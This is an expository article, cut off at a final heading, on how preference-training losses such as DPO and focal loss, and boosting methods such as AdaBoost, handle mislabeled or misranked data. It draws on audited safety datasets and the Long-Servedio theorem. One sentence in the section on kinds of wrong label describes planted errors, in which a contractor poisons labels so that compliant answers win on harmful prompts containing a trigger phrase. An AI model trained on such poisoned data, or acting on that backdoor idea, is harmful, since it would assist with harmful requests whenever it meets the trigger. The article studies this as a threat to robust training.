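# When alignment training should emphasize its errors and when it should ignore them

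## What does it mean for training to emphasize or ignore an error?

Preference training is the stage in which developers adjust a language model toward the answers that people want. It uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response a judge preferred. The judge may be a paid worker, but in most of the popular datasets it is now another language model, as Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Some of the labels are wrong, and others are right but contradict what the model has learned so far. How much each contradiction changes the model's parameters depends on the loss function, which is the formula that training tries to minimize. Some loss functions emphasize errors by changing the parameters more when the model disagrees more strongly with the label. Others make smaller changes when the disagreement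 is extreme, and in effect ignore those errors.

One pair from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 169,000 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, shows why it is hard to choose between emphasizing an error and ignoring it. A user who has had a few drinks asks about driving home and, after a question about reaction times, says they think they are fine. One reply suggests that the user try driving first, as a test. The other advises against driving if the user feels drunk, and suggests a bus or an Uber. The first reply is labeled as better. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) include this pair in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* as an example from their audit of the dataset. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as arbitrator, and its verdict was to reverse the label. A model that has learned from thousands of other pairs to discourage drunk driving will misrank this one, meaning that it will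 rank the two replies the opposite way from the label, even though the model's ranking is right.

The flip may have happened because a worker lost track of which question was on the screen, though for this pair that is a guess. Bai, Jones and colleagues explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that workers chose the more helpful response for the helpfulness half of the data and the more harmful one for the other half, in which they tried to provoke bad behavior. Confusing the two questions would produce exactly this label.

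A model can also misrank a pair because the pair is ambiguous. In PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset, a user asks how to conceal a license plate in order to steal gas. The response labeled better says that hiding the plate in the trunk would be more useful, and the other asks whether anything would actually help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) treats this label as inverted because the preferred response assists with the theft. That seems too confident. The preferred response is barely coherent and the other isn't a refusal either, so competent judges could easily disagree about which is better, and we can learn little from a model ranking the pair "wrongly".

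Other pairs have correct labels. Song and colleagues give a second drunk-driving example, in which a user wants help cheating their way out of a charge and the labeled winner is a flat refusal. The losing reply asks whether the user would like help making sense of their life or actually wants help to cheat. A model that has learned a general preference for warm, inquiring replies might rank the losing reply higher until late in training, which would make this a hard pair. A model might also rank the refusal lower because the model generally complies with criminal requests, a real fault that safety training is meant to remove. Kumar and colleagues started from roughly this kind of model, using open models whose built-in safety behavior had been deliberately removed.

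Whether a label counts as flipped also depends on what it was meant to measure. In another HH-RLHF pair, the user asks for a senator's home address, and the response "Sure, what's your question?" is preferred to a refusal. That label is at least arguable as a judgment of helpfulness, but it is backwards for teaching safety. Kumar and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, classify the responses in 92,840 pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF as safe or unsafe. Only 11.8 percent of the pairs had a safe winner and an unsafe loser. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2 percent of the winners were unsafe, and in HH-RLHF, 87.2 percent of the losers were safe.

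Most of the pairs in those figures compare two unsafe responses or two safe ones, so the figures are not error rates. The published counts imply that inversions, in which an unsafe response is preferred to a safe one, make up about 0.3 percent of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 1.8 percent of the HH-RLHF pairs. Both shares are rough estimates, because they are smaller than the 7 percent of cases in which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with human annotators.

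A flipped label, an ambiguous pair, a hard pair and a real fault in the model can all produce the same negative margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and a standard preference loss is computed from that margin alone.

### From preferences to a margin

The number comes from a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden score r, and the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

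P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 4 gives 98.2 percent. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, some labels will contradict the scores even when nobody has made a mistake, because judges split when two responses are close. When the scores differ by 4, a contrary label should turn up only about once in 56 judgments, so seeing one is strong evidence that the scores are off. The model doesn't account for workers who click the wrong button. Training emphasizes errors because of this assumption. If every label is drawn from Bradley-Terry, a very surprising label is very informative, and the scores should move a lot.

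In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to produce the scores. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Developers choose the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable by minimizing −log σ(r_w − r_l) over the dataset, where r_w and r_l are the scores of the labeled winner and loser. Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model itself to maximize the score minus a penalty, scaled by a constant β, for drifting from a frozen copy called the reference model.

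Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. The penalized problem has a known exact solution. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x, the best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a normalizing sum over every possible response. Solving for the score gives

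r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the winner's and loser's scores. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in that difference. The term left in each score is the implicit reward, β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model.

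The margin m is the implicit reward of the labeled winner minus that of the labeled loser:

m = β log [π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)]

and the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on the pair is −log σ(m). It is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the explicit one.

Training normally starts with the model and the reference identical, so every pair has a margin of zero at the first step, however badly the model would have answered the prompt. The margin measures only what training has changed since then. If the model already misranked a pair before training, that pair's margin turns negative only if training on other pairs pushes the model further in the wrong direction. Kumar and colleagues, whose method replaces the reference model between stages, instead compare the plain probabilities of the two responses. A pair can be misranked on that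 measure but not on the margin.

### How hard the loss pushes

Gradient descent moves the parameters downhill on the loss, so the force on a pair is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to m. This is the weight function. For DPO it takes one line, given that the derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)σ(−m):

−d/dm [−log σ(m)] = σ(m)σ(−m) / σ(m) = σ(−m)

The reference model is fixed, so the chain rule gives the full update for the pair as

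β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(w|x) − ∇ log π(l|x)]

The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, which makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable. The factor σ(−m) sets the size of the update. It is 0.98 at a margin of −4, 0.88 at −2, 0.5 at zero and 0.12 at +2. Ordinary reward models train on the same function of the score difference, so RLHF places the same emphasis on errors as DPO.

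Rafailov and colleagues thought the factor mattered, because the language model could degenerate when they removed it and pushed equally on every pair. This result is good evidence for having some weight function, but weaker evidence for emphasizing misranked pairs in particular. Removing the factor ends the extra emphasis on misranked pairs, but it also makes training keep pushing on pairs the model already ranks correctly, which lowers the losing response's probability without end. The ablation cannot show which of these two changes caused the degeneration.

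Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that older classification losses can replace DPO's loss, each as a function of the same margin. DPO uses the logistic loss. The exponential loss, used in the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, is steeper, and in early 2024 Tang and colleagues listed no preference-training method that used it. At the other end of the range is the sigmoid loss, σ(−m), which Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, include in a class they recommend for noisy labels. The losses in this class are symmetric, meaning that the loss at m and the loss at −m always add up to the same constant. For the sigmoid loss the constant is 1, so no pair's loss can exceed 1, however strongly the model disagrees with the label.

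| Loss | Formula | Weight function | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (AdaBoost) | e^(−m) | e^(−m) | 54.6 | 1 | 0.018 |
| Logistic (DPO) | −log σ(m) | σ(−m) | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Sigmoid | σ(−m) | σ(m)σ(−m) | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 |

Only the ratios within a row are meaningful, because multiplying a loss by a constant is the same as changing the learning rate. Suppose the drunk-driving pair has a margin of −4. Under the exponential loss, its pull is 54.6 times that of a pair on which the model is undecided. Under DPO, its pull is about twice that of an undecided pair. Under the sigmoid loss, it is about a fourteenth, the same as for a pair that the model ranks correctly with a margin of +4.

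The sigmoid loss is clearly the best of the three for that label. But if the correctly labeled refusal is at −4 instead, the sigmoid loss ignores it too, and a model that has drifted into helping with crimes gets almost no correction from the example that reveals the problem. A loss whose weight falls again at very negative margins is called redescending. Every such loss limits the effect of wrong labels but also weakens the correction of the model's worst errors.

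Other common losses weight errors differently. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), has a constant weight until the margin reaches 1 and zero weight after that. The squared loss, (m − 1)², has the weight 2(1 − m), which is 10 at a margin of −4 and keeps growing as the margin falls. At a margin of +4 the weight is −6, which pushes the margin back down. Heavily emphasizing misranked pairs and discouraging overconfidence on the rest are therefore separate properties, and a method can have both.

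DPO's weight never exceeds 1, so a single bad label cannot dominate an update as it can under AdaBoost's exponential loss. But this cap doesn't limit how long bad labels can keep influencing training. The weight stays above 0.88 until the margin rises past −2, and it is still half its maximum when the model is indifferent. As long as the model ranks some kind of pair against the label, each new pair of that kind gets most of the maximum weight. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this strategy aggressive. When a model strongly prefers the labeled loser, the label may be wrong, yet DPO increases the weight. The losses proposed in *ROPO* and *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bring the weight back down at negative margins.

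Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open nine-billion-parameter model, with DPO for one pass through HH-RLHF and tracked a sample of 2,835 pairs whose labels their arbitrator had judged faulty. At step 100 these pairs had nearly the same loss as a clean sample. By step 1,200 their average loss had risen to 0.955, well above the 0.693 of a model that favors neither response, while the clean sample's had fallen to 0.543. The model ranked 41 percent of the faulty pairs in agreement with their labels, against 71 percent of the clean ones. The extra weight DPO gave the faulty pairs was not enough to overcome the influence of the rest of the data.

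A pair with the faulty labels' average loss of 0.955 has a margin of about −0.47 and a DPO weight of 0.62. A pair with the clean labels' average loss of 0.543 has a margin of about 0.33 and a weight of 0.42. So DPO was pushing perhaps one and a half times as hard on a typical faulty label as on a typical clean one. At those margins, the exponential loss would push about 2.2 times as hard, and the sigmoid loss would treat the two alike. Some pairs surely had margins much further from zero than these averages. Still, margins of ±4 exaggerate how much the choice of loss matters in a short run, because most pairs stay near zero, where the losses' weights differ less. Margins can spread further with longer training or repeated passes over the same pairs.

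### The kinds of wrong label

How much a wrong label costs, under any of these losses, depends on how it came about.

Random noise flips the label on every pair with the same probability η, regardless of content. A worker who misclicks on one comparison in fifty produces random noise with η = 0.02. Random noise is the standard assumption in theoretical work and the mildest case. Liang and colleagues proved that if the true probability of a preference is P, the ideal DPO solution on noisy data shifts it to P + (1 − 2P)η. At a noise rate of 20 percent, a preference that should be 98.2 percent becomes 78.9 percent, and the ideal margin shrinks from 4 to about 1.3. The model is then less confident than it should be, but it still ranks the responses in the right order, provided that η stays below one half and there is enough data.

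Instance-dependent noise affects some pairs more than others. Two refusals of the same request, one slightly warmer than the other, will get far more wrong labels than a refusal paired with working instructions for a bomb.

A systematic error goes in the same direction every time raters see a recognizable kind of response. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always favors GPT-4's answers over those of an older model, whatever their quality. They treat this as noise with a different error rate for each position in a pair, and argue that it reduces to random noise because swapping the two responses also swaps the label. The argument works if position is unrelated to content, but in their example position depends on which model wrote the response. The annotator is wrong on every pair in which GPT-4 gave the worse answer and right on all the others, and shuffling the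 responses doesn't change which pairs those are. An error rate of 100 percent on one side also exceeds the limit of one half that their noise model sets. When raters err consistently enough, the trained model learns the error, and the occasional correct labels are the ones with negative margins.

Planted errors are wrong labels that someone inserts on purpose. For example, a hostile contractor could mark the compliant response as the better one on every harmful prompt that contains a certain phrase, and leave every other label correct.

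## What did boosting show about emphasizing errors when labels are wrong?

AdaBoost, one of the most successful learning algorithms of the 1990s, failed even when labels were wrong at random, which is the mildest way for labels to be wrong. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced it in 1996 as a method of boosting, which means combining many weak classifiers into an accurate one. A weak classifier only has to do somewhat better than a coin flip, so it can be as crude as a rule that calls an email spam if it contains the word "free". AdaBoost makes the combination accurate by emphasizing errors.

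### How AdaBoost works

AdaBoost gives every training example the same weight at the start and then repeats four steps:

1. Find the weak rule with the smallest weighted error q, which is the share of the total weight on examples that the rule gets wrong.
2. Give that rule a vote of a = ½ ln((1 − q)/q), so that more accurate rules get larger votes.
3. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by e^a and the weight of every other example by e^(−a).
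4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The final classifier adds up the votes of all the rules and goes with the majority.

If ten emails each have a weight of 0.1 and the first rule misclassifies three of them, its weighted error is 0.3 and its vote is ½ ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.42. After rescaling, each of the three misclassified emails has a weight of 0.167 and each of the other seven has 0.071, so the three errors make up half of the total weight. The same thing happens after every round. The rule AdaBoost just used is therefore no better than a coin flip on the new weights, and the next rule has to differ from it.

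An example's margin is the total vote for its label minus the total vote against it. Before rescaling, the example's weight is proportional to e^(−margin), the weight function of the exponential loss. Every misclassified example has an exponential loss of at least 1, so the average loss is at least the share of examples the classifier gets wrong. The round above multiplies the average loss by 0.917. If AdaBoost can always find a rule with a weighted error of at most 40 percent, each round multiplies the loss by 0.98 or less. With 1,000 examples, about 340 rounds bring the average loss below 1/1,000, so no training errors remain.

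The argument only works if a useful rule exists for every weighting of the data, and a wrong label makes such a rule harder to find. Suppose one of the three misclassified emails has a flipped label. The second rule corrects the other two, but misses the flipped email and one new one. After the second round, the flipped email holds 35 percent of the total weight. To be useful, the third rule then has to either fit the wrong label or be right on nearly everything else.

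### Flipped labels in nine data sets

Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, measured how much wrong labels hurt AdaBoost. The weak classifiers were decision trees, which classify an example through a sequence of simple tests. The paper compared AdaBoost with other methods, including bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives no extra weight to errors. On 33 standard data sets with no added noise, AdaBoost was significantly better than a single tree on 17 and never worse. It was better than bagging on eight and worse on one.

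Dietterich then flipped 5, 10 or 20 percent of the labels in nine of the data sets and repeated the comparison.

| Labels flipped | AdaBoost against a single tree | AdaBoost against bagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 wins, 0 losses, 3 ties | 5 wins, 0 losses, 4 ties |
| 5% | 3 wins, 3 losses, 3 ties | 1 win, 5 losses, 3 ties |
| 10% | 2 wins, 3 losses, 4 ties | 1 win, 6 losses, 2 ties |
| 20% | 3 wins, 6 losses, 0 ties | 0 wins, 6 losses, 3 ties |

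AdaBoost's lead over bagging had already reversed when 5 percent of the labels were flipped. The test labels contained the same share of flips, which raises every method's measured error but shouldn't favor any of them. Dietterich pointed out that the significance test was lenient, so a few of these wins and losses may be due to chance, but a swing from 5–0 to 0–6 is hard to explain that way.

Dietterich also tracked the weights on one data set, in which 560 of the 2,800 training examples (20 percent) had flipped labels. These examples' share of the weight quickly rose to about half, so a flipped example had on average four times the weight of a clean one. The individual trees had error rates of about 45 percent, close to guessing.

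### The Long-Servedio theorem

The exponential weight seemed the likely cause because it has no upper limit. Researchers had already built versions that limit the weight. LogitBoost uses the logistic loss, as DPO does, so its weight never exceeds a fixed maximum. MadaBoost gives every misclassified example the same weight, however negative its margin. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) proved that no such change could solve the problem while the loss stayed convex.

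Their result covers every convex potential function, which is their term for a loss that is convex, has a continuous derivative, never rises as the margin grows, slopes downward at a margin of zero and approaches zero for large margins. Convexity means the weight never falls as the margin becomes more negative, which rules out every redescending loss. The exponential, logistic and MadaBoost losses qualify.

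The theorem applies to any noise rate η strictly between 0 and 1/2 and any convex potential function. For each such pair, there is a data set on which some weighted vote of the available rules classifies all the clean examples correctly, with a positive margin, but the vote that minimizes the loss on the noisy labels gets half of the clean examples wrong. More data would not help, because the proof uses the exact noisy distribution, in which each label is wrong with probability η.

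The data set has just four examples, all with the true label +1. Each is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and the classifier outputs the sign of a·x₁ + b·x₂, where a and b are the votes to be learned. The examples depend on a small positive number γ:

- The "large-margin" example is at (1, 0).
- The "puller" is at (γ, 5γ).
- Two identical "penalizers" are at (γ, −γ).

Any positive a with b = 0 classifies all four examples correctly, but training doesn't produce such a solution. To see why, suppose the loss is logistic, γ = 0.05, and η = 0.1, so one label in ten is flipped. The ideal score for every example is then ln 9, or about 2.2, which corresponds to 90 percent confidence in +1. If b is zero, the puller and the penalizers reach that score only when a is about 44. The large-margin example would then have a score of about 44 too, and each of its flipped copies would have a margin of about −44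 and a very large loss.

So the flipped copies of one easy example keep a low. It settles at about 2.92, where the flipped copies push it down about twice as hard as the correct copies push it up, even though there are nine times as many correct copies. The other examples supply the rest of the upward push, but only weakly, because their first coordinate is so small.

Nothing limits b in the same way, because the large-margin example's second coordinate is zero. Raising b by 1 raises the puller's score by 0.25 and lowers each penalizer's by only 0.05, so the total loss keeps falling until b reaches about 3.54. Because b is then larger than a, each penalizer's score is negative, at 0.05 × (2.92 − 3.54), or about −0.03. The classifier therefore gets both penalizers wrong, which is half of the examples, even though their own flipped copies did little to cause this.

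The theorem lets γ depend on the loss and the noise rate, and the result depends on which γ is chosen. At γ = 0.06, the same calculation gives a classifier that classifies all four examples correctly.

Two standard precautions against overfitting, stopping training early and limiting the total size of the votes, also fail. To show that early stopping fails, Long and Servedio rotated the four examples so that one of the weak rules points exactly in the bad direction, and the booster picks that rule in its first round. For any fixed limit on the total size of the votes, they constructed another data set on which the error comes as close to one half as desired.

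They also ran an experiment with simple yes-or-no rules, to which the proof doesn't apply. They generated 100 data sets of 4,000 examples with the same three types of example, and flipped 10 percent of the labels. An equal vote of all 21 rules would have classified every clean example correctly. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33 percent for AdaBoost, 30 percent for LogitBoost and 27 percent for MadaBoost. Limiting the weight helped a little, but all three errors are far above the 10 percent that the flipped labels alone could explain.

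### Giving up on hopeless examples

The theorem leaves out losses that are not convex, and Freund had already designed a booster around one. BrownBoost, which Freund (2001), in *An Adaptive Version of the Boost by Majority Algorithm*, introduced, gives up on examples that it is unlikely ever to get right. It has a clock t that runs from 0 to 1 during training, and at time t the weight of an example with margin m is proportional to

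exp(−(m + c(1 − t))² / (2(1 − t)))

where c is a constant. The weight is largest at a margin of −c(1 − t) and falls off on both sides. With c = 2, an example stuck at a margin of −4 starts with about 14 percent of the maximum weight. Halfway through, it has about 0.01 percent. A badly misclassified example can still recover early in training, but later there is too little time left, and the remaining effort goes to examples near the boundary.

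Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, later introduced RobustBoost, which uses a similar moving potential. Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, tested both algorithms on data generated with Long and Servedio's construction. They used 1,600 training examples and 200 rounds, and measured errors against the true labels. The data had a narrow-gap version, in which the clean classes are barely separated, and a wide-gap version, in which they are further apart.

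| Data and noise rate | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap, 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| Narrow gap, 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| Narrow gap, 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |
| Wide gap, 10% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Wide gap, 20% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Wide gap, 30% | 12% | 11% | 4% | 3% |

Giving up on examples clearly works on data where convex losses fail, and a wider gap removes much of the need for it. On ordinary data the benefit was small. With 20 percent of the labels flipped in a set of satellite images, BrownBoost had a 97.5 percent chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, against 96.8 percent for AdaBoost. Without flipped labels, BrownBoost was slightly worse, at 97.7 percent against 98.3, probably because it gave up on some examples that were hard but correctly labeled.

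Both algorithms also need an estimate, ε, of the share of examples to give up on, and a low estimate can cause many errors. When the true noise rate was 10 percent and ε was 8 percent, Cheamanunkul and colleagues found that BrownBoost and RobustBoost each misclassified 40 percent of the training examples, measured against their true labels. With ε at 12 percent, the error rate fell to 14 percent for BrownBoost and zero for RobustBoost. For the comparison in the table, they therefore started ε at zero and raised it a little whenever training got stuck.

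A non-convex loss is also harder to minimize, because training can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. *Smoothly Giving up* (2023) offers a compromise called AdaBoost.α, in which a single setting moves the loss gradually from AdaBoost's exponential through other convex losses to non-convex ones. The user still has to choose the value of that setting.

### Is the model to blame?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that most readers of the theorem blamed the convex loss for a failure caused by the linear classifier. The four examples all have the label +1, so a classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 is perfect. A weighted vote of x₁ and x₂ can't do this, because it has no constant term. A decision tree can, and the paper shows that a booster with a convex loss learns the best possible prediction on these data in a single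 step if it builds a tree. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples, also succeeds. In experiments with four convex losses, only the linear classifiers failed.

Long and Servedio had pointed out this limitation themselves. Their linear classifier must make either a few errors with very high loss or many with low loss, because it can't raise its confidence on the small examples without raising it far more on the large one. A more flexible model could give every example the same modest score of 2.2, and then no flipped label would cause an especially large loss.

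This reply is convincing for the four-point data set, but it doesn't explain Dietterich's results. AdaBoost combined decision trees there, which are flexible models, and still did worse than bagging. The data probably explain the difference. In Long and Servedio's setting, training includes every example with both labels in the right proportions, so a flexible model can learn that +1 is right 90 percent of the time. In most real data sets, an example appears once, with one label. If that label is wrong, a model flexible enough to treat the example separately can memorize the error, and richer models do this more easily.

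Mansour and colleagues leave open whether other practical combinations of model, convex loss and algorithm break down in similar ways.

### A loss with no emphasis

Another possible reply to the theorem is to stop emphasizing errors. In 2015, Van Rooyen and colleagues proposed the "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, which has a weight of 1 at every margin. The loss is convex, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it keeps falling below zero as the margin grows. Random noise multiplies its average push by 1 − 2η and leaves the direction unchanged. If the size of the votes is capped, training on noisy labels therefore produces the same classifier as training on clean ones.

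That classifier may do no better than guessing, however, even on data with no wrong labels. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, constructed such a data set. All the labels are again +1. A quarter of the data is at (1, 0), a quarter is at (γ, √(1 − γ²)), and half is at (γ, −2γ). For the unhinged loss, the best votes of a fixed total size point toward the average of the labeled examples. At γ = 0.05, the average is about (0.288, 0.200), which gives the third group a score of 0.05 × 0.288 − 0.1 × 0.200, or about −0.006. The classifier therefore gets that half of the data wrong, although a perfect linear classifier exists.

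The unhinged loss fails here because it gives every example the same weight. Training gains as much from making a correct answer more confident as from fixing a wrong one, so it does not prioritize the third group. Long and Servedio say that AdaBoost can boost because it puts extra weight on misclassified examples. The unhinged loss is robust to noise only in the sense that noise doesn't make its result worse, and here the result was already as bad as guessing without noise.

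Other researchers have gotten reasonable accuracy with the unhinged loss on natural data, so this is also a worst case. But when Rafailov and colleagues removed DPO's weighting factor, which in effect gave them the unhinged loss, the language model degenerated.

### From boosting to preference training

The theorem covers the logistic loss, so the upper limit on DPO's weight does not by itself protect against wrong labels. Whether the rest of the theorem applies to DPO depends on the model, the data and the length of training.

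A reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that the rest of the network extracts from the prompt and response. If developers freeze the rest of the network and train only the weights in that sum, the margin of a pair is a linear combination of feature differences, as in Long and Servedio's setting. The margin also can't have a constant term, because swapping the two responses must reverse its sign, so the model can't handle the four-point example as the decision tree did, by always answering +1.

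Training the whole network, by contrast, can change the features themselves, so the network can lower its confidence on one kind of pair without disturbing the others. Random noise then mostly shrinks the margins, as Liang and colleagues' analysis of the ideal DPO solution predicts, without changing the ranking. A large network can also memorize individual labels, so the more serious risk is probably the one in Dietterich's experiment.

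The data sets in the theorem are worst cases, and the logistic loss no longer failed when γ moved from 0.05 to 0.06. Still, a similar pattern could plausibly occur in safety data. A model quickly becomes confident on an easy example, such as a refusal paired with working bomb instructions, so a flipped label there gets a large negative margin. Pairs that differ only in how carefully they handle a sensitive question resemble the penalizers, because their features differ much less. Flipped labels on the obvious pairs could then mostly harm the model's judgment on the subtle ones. Nobody has shown this in a real preference data set, and it would happen only if the two kinds of pair share features that the network can't easily separate.

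Boosting also goes over the same examples for hundreds of rounds, and a mislabeled example's weight can compound each time. Preference training usually makes only a few passes. In Song and colleagues' single pass, the extra weight DPO put on faulty labels was far smaller than the fourfold weight in Dietterich's boosted trees. A short run also gives a model less opportunity to memorize wrong labels. But a short run doesn't protect a model that is restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features, since Long and Servedio's booster could go wrong in its first round.

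## Does emphasizing misranked pairs improve preference training?

Results from boosting can't settle whether emphasizing misranked pairs helps preference training, but researchers have also tested this directly, with new loss functions and by choosing which pairs to train on. Their results conflict, partly because some of the experiments didn't test what their designers intended.

### Why errors might deserve extra weight

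Once a model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, further training on that pair is mostly wasted. Suppose 900 pairs have a margin of +4 and 100 have a margin of −2. If every pair counted equally, 90 percent of the training weight would go toward making the model more confident where it is already right. Under DPO, the 100 misranked pairs get about 84 percent of the weight. DPO therefore already emphasizes misranked pairs, and the question is whether emphasizing them more helps.

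Emphasizing misranked pairs might help when those pairs are rare, since common pairs can outweigh them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The model's single parameter can raise the middle response's probability only by lowering the best one's. In 50 of the 60 training comparisons, the middle response faced the worst one. After DPO, the best response had a probability of 21 percent, the lowest of the three. With ten comparisons of each kind, it had 48 percent. DPO gives errors extra weight, but this can at most double a comparison's initial weight, and the common comparison outnumbered the others five to one.

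Vitaly Feldman made a more general argument about rare examples in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). Many natural datasets have a long tail, with a few common kinds of example and many rare ones, some of which appear only once. A learning algorithm can infer little about how to label a rare kind from the other examples, so it has to either guess or memorize the one label it was given. Feldman proved that if the tail is long enough, an algorithm that doesn't memorize such labels will do worse on new data than one that does.

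Suppose a preference dataset has 80,000 pairs, and there are 8,000 unusual kinds of dangerous request, each making up one in 80,000 requests. About 2,900 of these kinds would appear in the dataset exactly once, and together they would account for 3.7 percent of future requests. Preference training often goes through the data only once, so the model may not learn much from the single example of each kind unless that pair gets a large weight.

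But a flipped label on an ordinary pair can look like a correct label on a rare one. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, the same dataset has 4,000 flipped pairs, more than the number of one-off kinds. Memorizing both kinds of pair is still a good policy if each memorized label affects only very similar requests. A wrong label then does little harm, because correct labels on similar requests outweigh it. The argument for memorizing is much weaker if fitting one pair also changes the model's behavior elsewhere, as it did in Long and Servedio's linear classifier.

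### Focal loss

Focal loss takes weight away from solved examples. Lin and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for finding objects in images, where a detector has to check thousands of regions and nearly all of them are empty background. Each easy region has a tiny loss, but together they can outweigh the few regions that contain an object. If p = σ(m) is the probability that the model gives to a pair's label, the loss and its weight function are

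focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

weight = (1 − p)^γ · [(1 − p) − γ · p · log p]

Focal loss emphasizes errors mainly by reducing the weight of correctly ranked pairs. The setting γ controls the strength of this effect, and γ = 0 gives the ordinary logistic loss. At γ = 1, a pair with a margin of +4 gets about 1/660 of the weight of an undecided pair, compared with 1/28 under DPO. The weights of misranked pairs change much less. A pair at −4 gets 2.4 times the weight of an undecided pair, compared with 2.0 under DPO, and the weight levels off near 1 as the margin becomes more negative.

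Developers of reward models had taken up focal loss by 2024. InternLM2, a family of open models, used a variant that replaces the factor (1 − p)^γ with

(1 − 2 · max(p − ½, 0))^γ

This factor equals 1 for every misranked pair, so those pairs keep their ordinary weight. It falls toward zero as a correct ranking becomes more confident. The variant also discourages near-ties. At γ = 1, the weight jumps from 0.50 for a pair just below a tie to 0.85 for a pair just above it.

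Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared both versions with six other losses in *Skywork-Reward*. They trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on about 80,000 pairs with each loss and measured its accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (logistic) | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
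| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal, InternLM2 variant | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Squared error with margin | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The paper concludes that the Bradley-Terry loss is the best overall, but the top few losses are better described as tied. Focal loss averaged 0.2 points lower than Bradley-Terry, entirely because of its Chat score, and matched or beat Bradley-Terry in the other three categories. The only loss that clearly failed was cross-entropy, which scores each response separately instead of using the difference between the two.

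Changing the data made a bigger difference than changing the loss. When the team removed about 3,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with the test, the average score rose from 93.8 to 94.3, although removing leaked test questions should normally lower a score. Further cleaning left 66,000 pairs and raised the average to 96.3.

Miao, Liang and Du (2026) still used focal loss in *AdaJudge*, training reward models on about 40,500 human-labeled pairs with γ between 0.5 and 0.9. Their eight-billion-parameter model scored 71.1 on the RM-Bench benchmark, slightly above the 70.5 of the much larger Skywork model. This is weak evidence about focal loss, because the baselines they trained for comparison used the same loss. Their gains came from changes to how the model combines information from different parts of a response.

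The best evidence for this kind of weighting comes from reinforcement learning on math problems. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives less weight to problems that the model already solves most of the time. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose in all nine combinations of model and training algorithm, by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and accuracy on a single attempt never fell. The best weighting strength differed between settings, and choosing it separately for each one probably inflates the gains a little. *Focal Reward* (2026) applies a similar idea to training with a grading rubric, shifting weight toward the criteria that responses still fail to meet.

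Math is unusually well suited to emphasizing errors because a program can check the answers. When a model's answer doesn't match a reliable answer key, the model is almost certainly wrong. But when a model disagrees with a preference label, the label may be wrong instead.

### Training on the hardest tenth

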